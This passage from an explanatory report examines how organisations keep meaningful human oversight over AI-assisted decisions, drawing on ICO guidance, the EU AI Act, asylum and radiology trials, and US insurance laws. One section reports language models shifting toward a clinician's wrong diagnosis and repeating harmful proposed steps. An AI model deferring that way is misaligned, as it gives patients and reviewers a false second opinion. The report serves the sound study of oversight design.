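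The limits are tighter for sensitive data, such as information about health. If the hardship office's decisions drew on applicants' illnesses, it could fully automate them only with explicit consent, or where the law required or authorised the decision and there was a substantial public interest. (A contract can take the place of legal authority, but hardship payments do not depend on one.)

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's draft guidance gives five marks of meaningful involvement. The person should:

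- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

A person must be meaningfully involved in every decision, so occasional spot-checks are not enough. Designing the system does not count as involvement, and a decision is still automated if a person only types in the data. One of the guidance's examples of failure is a bank whose software sets credit limits from customers' spending and repayment history, with no human review unless a customer challenges the result. By the same standard, a reviewer who could veto a refusal but lets it pass unread is not meaningfully involved.

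Parliament chose a weaker standard for the intelligence services, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision that someone could have vetoed but didn't would fall outside that definition.

The ICO's five marks come close to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer, although the regulator does not mention self-control or good intentions. Speed can affect whether a reviewer meets them. A caseworker with ten minutes can take account of the relevant data in a hardship application. If a manager cut her time to thirty seconds, she would keep her formal authority, but it is hard to see how she could still take account of that data.

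This guidance is not yet final. The consultation has closed, and the ICO's *Technology* page gives winter 2026 as the publication date. A later statutory code of practice is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). Ministers can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that define what counts as meaningful involvement. Meanwhile, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement human involvement inconsistently.

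### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding an output or stopping the system. Apart from a special rule for some biometric identification, it does not require a person to approve each output. An office could therefore use a system that satisfies Article 14 and still make decisions in a way that Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits.

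The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the Act. The new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out, and Article 14 is in the second of them. NautaDutilh gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for standalone systems in areas such as recruitment, creditworthiness and access to essential services. This would probably be the date for the hardship office if it were in the EU.
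- **2 August 2028** for systems embedded in regulated products such as medical devices, a category that can include software for reading head scans.

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay partly to the wish to have technical standards ready before the requirements apply. The delay does not affect Article 22, so an EU office that automates refusals today cannot wait until December 2027 to consider who reviews them.

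### Sorting the steps

Applied to the eight steps of a typical workflow, the tests give roughly the following result.

| Group | Step | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up freely | Gathering information | If software collects documents from a fixed list, a missing or mismatched one is easy to see |
| Speed up with a check | Summarising | Omissions are hard to see, so the reviewer needs the original documents to hand |
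| Speed up with a check | Routing | Staff can change the order of a queue, but someone has to sample the cases that no person will see |
| Speed up with a check | Recommending | Staff may follow the recommendation so often that it settles the outcome |
| Speed up with a check | Carrying out | A letter is quick to check, but some actions are hard to undo |
| Speed up with a check | Checking afterwards | Software can search thousands of cases for patterns, and people judge what the patterns mean |
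| Keep at human pace | Framing the question | It is a choice about values, and a mistake affects every case |
| Keep at human pace | Deciding refusals and exceptions | They affect people's entitlements, may come too late to undo and often need judgement |

Keeping a step at human pace doesn't have to slow the whole process. The hardship office frames its question once, not 240 times a day, so a month of argument about it doesn't lengthen any applicant's wait. Caseworkers can also decide sooner if the files they receive are complete.

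The last row covers only refusals and exceptions. A mistaken approval wastes public money but does not leave anyone hungry, so there is less reason to keep a person involved in approvals. Some American states make a similar distinction when they forbid health insurers to let software alone refuse treatment.

### Whether steps can be judged one at a time

A sceptic could object to all these tests because early steps shape later ones. How an office frames its question determines which documents it gathers, and a summary can influence its reader. A step might therefore pass every test and still largely settle the outcome before anyone decides.

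The objection is right about how steps interact, and the hardship office's figures show how much this can matter. AI cuts summarising from 12 minutes to one, which saves $5.50 per summary. Suppose an extra 2% of summaries omit a fact that would change the decision, and each wrong decision again costs $2,000. If caseworkers open the original documents and catch 90% of the omissions, the added loss averages $4 per summary, so the faster step still saves money. If they use the same software but read only the summary and catch none, the added loss averages $40, and the faster step loses money.

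The office can judge each step by its effect on the final decision. If it judged only the workflow as a whole, it might learn that its decisions had got worse without knowing which step was responsible. To test the AI summaries, it could take a sample of past applications, have some caseworkers decide them from the summaries and others from the full files, and compare the results. If the two groups disagree about whom to refuse more often than two groups with the full files would, the summaries are affecting the decisions themselves.

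The office would also have to repeat the calculation whenever it changed a later step. When caseworkers check the originals, the faster summaries gain only $1.50 per application, and that gain would disappear if the share of omissions the caseworkers caught fell from 90% to 86%. A manager could cause that drop by giving caseworkers less time to decide, even if the summarising software stayed the same.

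## Gathering information, summarising and recommending

AI can save the most time before anyone makes a decision. In the hardship office, gathering and summarising documents took 42 of the 60 minutes spent on each application, and AI cuts those 42 minutes to six. Having AI also recommend a decision saves no more time if the caseworker still spends ten minutes deciding, but a manager may expect her to decide faster once the software proposes an answer.

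These steps can also steer the decision without anyone noticing. If the summary omits that an applicant's partner controls the bank account, the caseworker may refuse a payment she would otherwise have approved as an exception. If the summary opens with the applicant's two earlier grants and mentions the broken boiler last, the application looks weaker even though nothing is missing. And if the screen shows a recommendation to refuse before the caseworker has read anything, she may read the file looking for reasons to refuse.

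Gathering information carries a similar risk when software selects what is relevant. A caseworker can't see a document that the software classed as irrelevant and didn't fetch, and she may not notice that a document it did fetch is out of date.

### Asylum cases at the Home Office

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has tried using AI to gather and summarise information in asylum cases, where a wrong refusal can send someone back to danger. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots of two tools between May and December 2024. One uses a large language model to summarise applicants' interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other is a search assistant that finds and summarises official notes on the applicant's country.

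| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Staff using the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Staff in the comparison group | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Users who doubted the output | 23% were not fully confident | 5% were not confident |
| Users who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

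The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the time spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that review time fell from about 72 minutes to 49. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 when staff wrote the decision. Quality checks on a sample of decisions gave similar results with and without each tool.

The time savings are plausible but rough, because staff logged their own cases and the ministry chose offices that were available rather than typical. The finding on quality is weaker, because the pilot tested only summaries that a person had already checked. Technical specialists read every AI interview summary before the decision-makers did and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Without this check, about one case in eleven would have started from a faulty summary. The 23 minutes also don't include the specialists' time. The assumption that 2% of the hardship office's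 summaries have a decisive omission looks realistic by comparison, since only two in every nine faulty summaries would need to have a decisive fault.

The 23% probably represents six people, because only 26 answered the survey. They had doubts because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot simple, and some users said they saved little time because the references were missing.

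It is harder to tell where the 23-minute saving came from. In an April 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister said that decision-makers must read all the evidence before they decide. If they do, a summary can still save time by refreshing their memory of a long interview, and some users described it that way. But if some read less of the transcript, part of the decision rests on the summary instead. The Home Office relied on interviews with users to find out which was happening, and nobody interviewed thought the summary had influenced them. People may not notice such influence, so a log of who opened the transcript would have been better evidence.

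The search tool has a stronger safeguard, because its designers required staff to go to the full country note. But in a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, lawyers object that both tools create new text for the decision-maker instead of only indexing the sources. Every asylum decision-maker can now use the search tool, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*. In *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), the campaigners call for independent review of published findings and thorough guidance for caseworkers. The ministry's own researchers also recommended a full evaluation after deployment.

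### Radiology reports drafted by AI

Hospitals have measured AI drafting more closely. AI can now draft a radiologist's report of what an X-ray shows within seconds of the image being taken. The draft both summarises the image and recommends findings.

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied AI-drafted X-ray reports in live care across a 12-hospital American health system. They compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported with a draft against 11,980 that the same radiologists had earlier reported without one. Average reporting time fell 15.5%, from 189 seconds to 160. Radiologists later corrected 16 of the earlier reports and 17 of the assisted ones, but this is weak evidence about accuracy because errors are corrected only if someone notices them. As a better test, colleagues rated 800 of the reports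 without knowing which had involved AI, and found no difference in accuracy.

These radiologists clearly did more than sign the AI's drafts. Their edits to a typical report amounted to 31% of the draft's word count for chest reports and 63% for other body parts. However, the study was not randomised, and radiologists could choose when to use a draft.

In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two junior radiologists report on each of 296 patients' X-rays, one with an AI draft and one without. The drafts cut the average reporting time by 18%, from 148 seconds to 121, and experts rated the assisted reports higher for quality. A senior radiologist then revised and finalised the reports, which gave patients a safeguard that the 27-second saving does not reflect.

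Savings in tests tend to be larger. In Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*, five radiologists read archived chest X-rays in 20 seconds instead of 34. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), a developer's test on CT scans, readers reported taking 13 minutes instead of 26. These were different tasks, but a hospital that budgets for a 40% or 50% saving based on these tests may well get 15%.

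One reason is that a doctor responsible for a real patient has to check everything. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) reports that physicians changed only about 8% of the AI's drafts but saved no significant time, because they still had to verify the other 92%. A poor draft can even slow doctors down. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 messages between patients and doctors, in which AI replies often created more editing than they saved. Quality also varies widely between products. The RSNA, the North American radiology society, reports that a radiologist compared four models for chest X-rays and found that the share of acceptable reports ranged from 28% to 67%, depending on the model.

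### Errors that survive the check

Doctors who check a draft do not always find its errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some of which contained errors. The physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, as epocrates reports, and 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe. These results are a good reason not to rely on the asylum officials' impression that the summaries had no influence.

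Radiologists have done better in at least one similar test. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), researchers planted one to three errors in half of the drafts. Three radiologists worked 24% faster with the drafts, and the number of serious errors did not rise significantly, but a test this small could easily have missed a moderate increase.

This is probably because a radiologist has the X-ray in front of her and has to look at it anyway, whereas a doctor answering a message may need to search the patient's record to see that a reply is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, also suggests that omissions may be the hardest errors to find.

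For the hardship office, this suggests putting the bank statement beside the summary on the same screen. Telling caseworkers to be careful would be easier but may not be enough, since the physicians in Biro's study were presumably already trying to be careful.

### Combining human and machine judgement

A recommendation proposes the outcome itself, in the hope that a person and an AI together will decide better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested this in 2024 by pooling 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. To compare results from different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation of the scores.

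*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In an example in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with AI 69%. Someone who is right little more than half the time will struggle to spot the AI's mistakes and will overrule some of its correct answers.

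Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who carried out the 2024 analysis, found the same pattern when they repeated it for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). There had been some reason to expect newer systems to change this. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found losses in decisions but gains in creating content, and no overall effect in its most recent studies, from 2022 and 2023.

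These results are not enough to justify removing the person from the decision. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and the experiments vary so widely that the average is a poor guide to any one office. The "better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because an organisation has to know in advance whether the person or the AI is better. A person who slightly lowers the average score may still be the only one who can explain a refusal and withdraw it.

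The more useful finding is that combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of the task than when both worked on the same part. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this analysis is exploratory and does not establish a cause. If the finding holds up, it favours having AI gather the documents and a person judge them over having AI judge first and a person judge again.

### When the advice is wrong

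Oversight exists mainly for the cases that the AI gets wrong, and an average can hide them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, saw an AI's answer with its sources, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists with AI changed 128 of 500 diagnoses from brain scans, 104 for the better and 24 for the worse, which is a similar ratio. An organisation that keeps people in the process to catch the AI's errors should worry about the changes for the worse, even though most managers would accept them in exchange for the improvements.

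Experiments that isolate wrong advice find much larger effects. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when they could see a visual explanation of it.

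AI can also mislead people by leaving things out. In a study of ten mammogram readers published in July 2026, the AI marked suspicious areas on the image but missed some of the cancers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers found a median of 71% of those missed cancers when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. False alarms did less harm, and readers using the AI were better at clearing healthy patients it had wrongly marked. The drop in detection resembles the problem with summaries, since an unmarked area, like an omitted fact, gives the reader nothing to question. But this was a pilot study, with only 14 missed cancers.

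Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less at the cancers the AI had missed, at 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That difference seems too small to explain the whole fall in detection. Perhaps some readers looked at the right place but were reassured because the AI hadn't marked it. If so, requiring caseworkers to open every document would help less than it seems to.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated a quantity on their own and again after seeing an AI's figure. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's figure, so someone who had said 40% and saw 60% would typically settle near 50%. The AI's influence appeared stronger under time pressure. A manager who adds AI recommendations and also shortens the time for deciding therefore weakens human oversight in two ways.

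### Who answers first

One remedy is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see an AI's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw it first scored 85%. Those who saw it second scored 82%, up from 75% unaided. The 3-point gap between the groups could easily be due to chance. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 9 percentage points higher than the other group on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for the patient.

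This trial therefore does not support the idea that answering first produces better decisions. However, the AI alone scored 87% on these cases (90% in the paper's abstract), so deferring to it was usually the right choice. The trial shows little about what happens when the AI is wrong, which is when an independent judgement should matter. Its results were also better than those of an earlier trial with 50 doctors, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, in which doctors with a language model scored 76% and doctors without one 74%, although the model alone did far better than either. Everett and colleagues had their AI lay out where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, which may have helped.

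Answering first took 57 seconds longer per case, on cases that took about 11 minutes. The difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

The dermatologists in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues also answered before seeing the AI's answer. In 48 decisions they were right and the AI was wrong, and they kept their answer in 31 of them. So recording a judgement first gives some protection, but the dermatologists still gave up about a third of these correct answers.

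Perhaps more usefully, a recorded judgement also shows the organisation how often the AI changes people's minds, and in which direction. If caseworkers see the recommendation first, nobody can tell whether they agree with it or just followed it.

### The AI as second reader

If the person decides first, the AI can check that decision for mistakes. This only works if the AI analyses the case independently. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to do so before considering the doctor's answer, but found signs that its analysis still shifted towards that answer.

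Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, then measured the drift in simulations with 61 published medical cases and 21 versions of eight models. Given an expert's reasoning, the models included the correct diagnosis 20 percentage points more often. Given reasoning that missed the diagnosis, they included it 5 points less often on average. GPT-4o, an older model, included it 30 points less often, while some newer models hardly changed. Many of them also repeated harmful next steps that the simulated clinician had proposed.

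A reviewer may mistake the AI's answer for a second opinion when the AI has only repeated the caseworker's answer. An office can avoid this by withholding the caseworker's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own. This takes none of the caseworker's time, and she needs to look again only when the two answers disagree. If they disagreed on 10% of the hardship office's 240 daily applications, and each disagreement took five minutes to resolve, the extra work would take two hours a day.

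*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports mixed results for the reverse order, in which the AI reads first and a person second. Final accuracy was lower, but the second readers were more willing to overturn a wrong reading by the AI than one by a colleague.

### Links to the source

Linking each claim to its source makes checking easier, and the asylum officials clearly felt the lack of such links. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes going further by generating a draft's conclusions only from findings that a radiologist has confirmed or that link to evidence. The draft would show where each part came from and flag unsupported claims.

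Links can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians to judge whether each source supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and no source seemed to support it, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers with apparent support may have been more plausible to begin with. Still, these physicians often gave up a correct answer even though they had already recorded it, had the sources in front of them and had to assess every source before answering again.

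Links to source documents are most useful for catching invented or misread facts. If the summary gives an applicant's income as $3,000 and the linked statement shows $300, the caseworker will see the error at once. Links don't reveal facts that the summary omits, so the office also needs a list of the documents in the file that the summary doesn't cite.

### A verdict or only the evidence

Another idea is to withhold the AI's recommendation so that people have to reason for themselves. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of something close to this. The researchers asked 228 critical care physicians how they would treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They picked complex cases, in which the AI often gave poor advice, and a panel of experts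 rated every possible treatment beforehand. Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice.

| What physicians saw | Best treatment chosen | Result if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Several options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice made a significant difference compared with no advice, but physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. Those given a recommendation chose exactly what it proposed more often than unaided physicians did, whether it was good or bad. But when it was poor, they also tended to choose something close to it, such as a slightly different dose, and these adjusted plans were often good. Some physicians wrote that the AI's advice had made them think harder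 about the patient.

Withholding a verdict is therefore not automatically safer. But the alternatives in this experiment were lists that also gave the AI's opinions, not a well-organised file of evidence without opinions. The physicians could also choose among many similar treatments, whereas a caseworker who sees "refuse" has no nearby option to adjust to. This makes the result more relevant to deciding the size of a payment than to deciding whether someone gets one.

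### What each safeguard is worth

At the hardship office's figures of 50 cents a minute and $2,000 per wrong decision, a one-minute safeguard pays for itself if it prevents one error in every 4,000 decisions. An error in a letter costs $50, so the same safeguard would have to prevent one bad letter in every 100.

By this measure, almost any safeguard on decisions is worth the time it takes, but that time has to come from the people who decide. Adding one minute to each of 240 applications a day takes four hours, in which they could have decided 24 more. If deciding is the step that limits the office's pace, the safeguard makes applicants wait longer, and the office should use the slower safeguards only where they are likely to matter. The times below are assumptions, consistent with the trials that measured time.

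| Safeguard | Main mistake it prevents | Added time | Where to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's | Drifting towards a wrong answer | 1 to 1.5 minutes | Refusals and exceptions, plus a sample of the rest to measure the AI's influence |
| AI as second reader | Overlooking a fact in the file | 0.5 minutes on average | All decisions that are hard to undo |
| Links to sources | Relying on an invented or misread fact | A few seconds per claim | Every summary |
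| Evidence without a verdict | Copying a wrong yes or no | None, if the reviewer would have read the file anyway | Exceptions that depend on what the scheme is for |
| A prompt to reflect | Agreeing without thinking | About 1 minute | Cases where the reviewer and the AI disagree |

Prompts have the least evidence to support them. The dermatologists were prompted to assess each source, and they still accepted well-supported mistakes. A question such as "What would change your mind?" might work better, but caseworkers would probably answer it without much thought if they had to do so for all 240 applications. It is better to ask it when there is a disagreement, because the caseworker then has something specific to think about.

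When a patient is deteriorating, even a minute's delay may be too long. In that case it makes more sense to show the doctor the AI's answer first and have someone review the decision soon afterwards.

### Signs that a summary is deciding the case

An office that uses AI summaries can look for several signs that caseworkers are deciding from the summary alone:

- They finish applications without opening the original documents, or sooner than anyone could have read them.
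- The reasons they give for refusals contain only facts from the summary, often in the same order and wording.
- Applicants win appeals on facts that were in the file all along but not in the summary.
- Two accurate summaries of the same file, with the facts in a different order, lead different caseworkers to different outcomes more often than two copies of one summary would.

The office needs the same figures from before it introduced AI, where available, because busy caseworkers skipped pages then too. No single sign is conclusive. A caseworker may reasonably decide a simple application from a good summary, and someone who opens every document may not read any of them. Successful appeals are the strongest evidence because they show that an omission changed an outcome, but they come late and only from applicants who appeal. Reordering the facts produces results within days and is the only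 one of these checks designed to detect the effects of framing.

If the signs are there, the office should stop treating the summary as preparation and apply the tests for a step that decides. It could give staff back the time to read the file, or have a second person check each summary against the documents, as the specialists did in the asylum pilot. Either would use up some of the 11 minutes the AI saved on summarising. The office may also face a legal problem, since a lawyer could argue that the CJEU's reasoning about credit scores also applies to summaries. EIN reports that the opinion on the Home Office's tools could already help asylum applicants challenge decisions in which officials used them.

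## Choosing which cases need a person

An office with a fixed number of caseworkers can spend more time on hard cases only by spending less on easy ones, and it makes that choice through routing. Software can sort the hardship office's 240 daily applications in seconds, but the sorting may also remove people from some decisions without a manager having chosen to remove them.

### Reordering a queue and removing the reader

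Sorting cases so that some go unread is a decision, and a hospital should test it as one even if it calls the sorting "triage". Putting head scans in the wrong order delays some patients' diagnoses, but filing scans unread because they were rated unlikely to show a problem determines the diagnosis without a person checking it.

When the queue never empties, reordering it can also amount to deciding cases. Suppose the hardship office receives 240 applications a day, can decide 210, and always takes those with the highest priority scores first. The backlog grows by 30 applications a day, and many of those with low scores will never reach a caseworker, which means the software has in effect refused them. A manager can detect this by checking the age of the oldest application in the queue.

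A US rule already treats a Medicare Advantage plan's failure to approve care in time as a decision if the delay would harm the patient's health, according to the text on FindLaw. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide benefits under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people.

### Confidence thresholds and learning to defer

The simplest way to choose cases for review is a confidence threshold. The software gives each output a score for how likely it is to be right, and the office sends every case below a cut-off to a person. This works best if the scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 95% of the outputs scored at 95% are right. To check this, the office can take past cases with known outcomes, group them by score and count the errors in each group.

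A threshold reflects the software's confidence, but not whether a person would do better. If a bank statement is illegible, the software's confidence in its answer may be only 60%, but a caseworker may do no better. Asking the applicant for another copy would be more useful. But the software may have 97% confidence in refusing an applicant whose partner controls the bank account, when an experienced caseworker would recognise the case as a possible exception.

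In learning to defer, developers train the system on records of how well the software and people did on past cases, to predict which will do better on a new one. In its basic form, the system sends a case to a person when the expected loss from the software's answer is greater than the expected loss from the person's answer plus a penalty for using the person's time. The method needs reliable records of human decisions on every kind of case, and its predictions go out of date when experienced staff leave or the remaining staff have less time.

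### When a review is worth its cost

An office can make a rougher version of this calculation by hand. Let p be the chance that the software's output is wrong, L the loss if the mistake takes effect, c the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and R the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, it is p(1 − c)L, plus the cost R. The review is therefore worthwhile when pL > p(1 − c)L + R, which simplifies to

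p × c × L > R

or, in words, when the chance of error times the share of errors caught times the loss is greater than the cost of the review. Dividing by cL gives the threshold: a person should look at the case when p > R/(cL).

In the hardship office, a ten-minute review costs $5 and a wrongful refusal costs $2,000. If a review catches half the errors, a refusal needs review when its chance of error is above 5/(0.5 × 2,000), or 0.5%. If a wrongful payment costs $200, an approval needs review only when its chance of error is above 5/(0.5 × 200), or 5%.

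An invented day shows what this does to the workload.

| What the software proposes | Applications | Chance of error | Cost of reviewing them all | Loss that review prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, clear case | 130 | 2% | $650 | $260 |
| Approve, doubtful case | 30 | 10% | $150 | $300 |
| Refuse | 80 | 2% | $400 | $1,600 |

Reviewing the clear approvals would cost more than it saves. If caseworkers review only the other 110 applications, deciding would take a little over 18 hours a day instead of 40. Senior staff with 35 hours a day for deciding could then spend 22 minutes on each refusal instead of ten, and might catch a larger share of errors.

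The rule assumes that reviewers never make things worse, but a caseworker may turn a correct approval into a wrongful refusal, which costs $2,000. If this happened in one in 500 reviews of correct approvals, it would add almost $4 to the cost of each review and raise the threshold for reviewing approvals from 5% to nearly 9%.

### Quick approvals and human refusals

Because a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a wrongful payment, the office has good reason to adopt one-sided automation, in which software can finalise an approval but only a person can refuse. Requiring a person to decide every refusal is simpler and safer than using the rule alone, which would also let software finalise refusals with less than a 0.5% chance of error. The office would have to check hundreds of refusals to establish that the error rate was that low, and an applicant has a claim to an explanation from someone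 who considered her case.

This arrangement has two side effects. People with unusual circumstances wait longer because their applications go to the slower queue, so the office should measure turnaround time separately for each queue. The caseworker also knows that every application she sees has failed the software's test for approval, which is a hint to refuse even if the screen shows no recommendation. Mixing some clear approvals into her queue would weaken the hint.

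### American laws on refusing treatment

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval, called prior authorisation, before providing a treatment. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) cites a survey, published in 2025, in which 68% of insurers selling individual major medical insurance were using or exploring AI to approve these requests and 12% to deny them. Many insurers were thus already leaning towards automating approvals but not denials.

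State laws now limit how insurers use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. California's law, in effect since January 2025, forbids insurers to use AI as the sole means of denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws in 2025. The Texas law is the strictest. It bars AI from making adverse decisions about medical necessity and allows insurers to use it only for administrative support or fraud detection.

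*7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026) lists seven more state laws. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) adds Indiana's law and a second Maryland law, which requires insurers to report quarterly whether they used AI in their adverse decisions. Two of the laws concern downcoding, which means paying a claim as if it were for a cheaper service.

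| State | Main limit | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Only a licensed physician or health professional may deny a request on grounds of medical necessity | 11 June 2026 |
| Iowa | AI may make the initial review but may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request | 1 July 2026 |
| Indiana | AI may not be the sole basis for downcoding; a health professional must review the medical record | 1 July 2026 |
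| Alabama | AI alone may not decide coverage | 1 October 2026 |
| Colorado | A qualified professional must review a denial on grounds of medical necessity | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia | A clinical peer must take part in the review before an adverse decision | 1 January 2027 |
| Utah | Whoever makes an adverse decision must use independent medical judgement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | A person must make or review every downcoding decision | 1 January 2028 |

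Silverboard and colleagues identify a common principle, that an insurer may use AI to assist its work but not as the sole basis for denying care. "Sole basis" is weak wording, because an insurer could comply by having a doctor spend a few seconds on each denial the software proposes. Some states require more. According to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), Washington's reviewers must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Insurers there must also report the percentage of their denials made with AI's help. Georgia does not allow AI to supersede the clinical peer's judgement.

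The federal rule for Medicare Advantage is also one-sided. If a plan expects to refuse care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review the request first, but the rule doesn't require this for approvals. Georgetown University's *The Trump Administration’s First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage* explains that the Biden administration proposed further safeguards, many of which were left out of the final rule in April 2025. State protections may not last, since President Trump sought to pre-empt most state regulation of AI in a December 2025 executive order. KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* describes the states as "in revolt" on the issue, and all the laws in the table came after the order.

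### Medicare's pilot in six states

The federal government is also trying one-sided automation in traditional Medicare, which has rarely required prior authorisation. In a pilot called WISeR, which began in six states in January 2026, private companies use AI and other tools to review requests for selected treatments. According to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the pilot aims for "auto-approvals" wherever possible and requires a human clinician to review every refusal.

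The payment scheme works against this safeguard. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company that refuses a request can earn a payment based on what Medicare would typically have spent on the treatment. CMS tries to offset this incentive by auditing decisions, cutting payments for inaccurate or late ones, and withholding or taking back the payment if the patient wins an appeal. But some wrongly refused patients will not appeal, and the company may keep its payment for refusing them.

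The human queue has also been slow. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters in which CMS warned four of the six companies about problems early in the pilot. In February, the company in New Jersey had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. Hospitals in Washington State reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

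The effect on patients is less clear. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain the records. Writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says they show widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of patient harm. Hanson, who examined the letters released in October, notes that they do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. The companies that replied blamed a rushed start. Even so, requiring human review of refusals does not ensure that the review is prompt or that the company doing it has no stake in the result.

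### When a quick approval does harm

The main objection to one-sided automation is that wrongful approvals also do harm. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company sells decision software to banks and insurers, told Mills that a firm can automate more of its decisions while "approving bad loans or paying claims it shouldn't". People who receive money by mistake are unlikely to complain, so these errors can continue longer than wrongful refusals.

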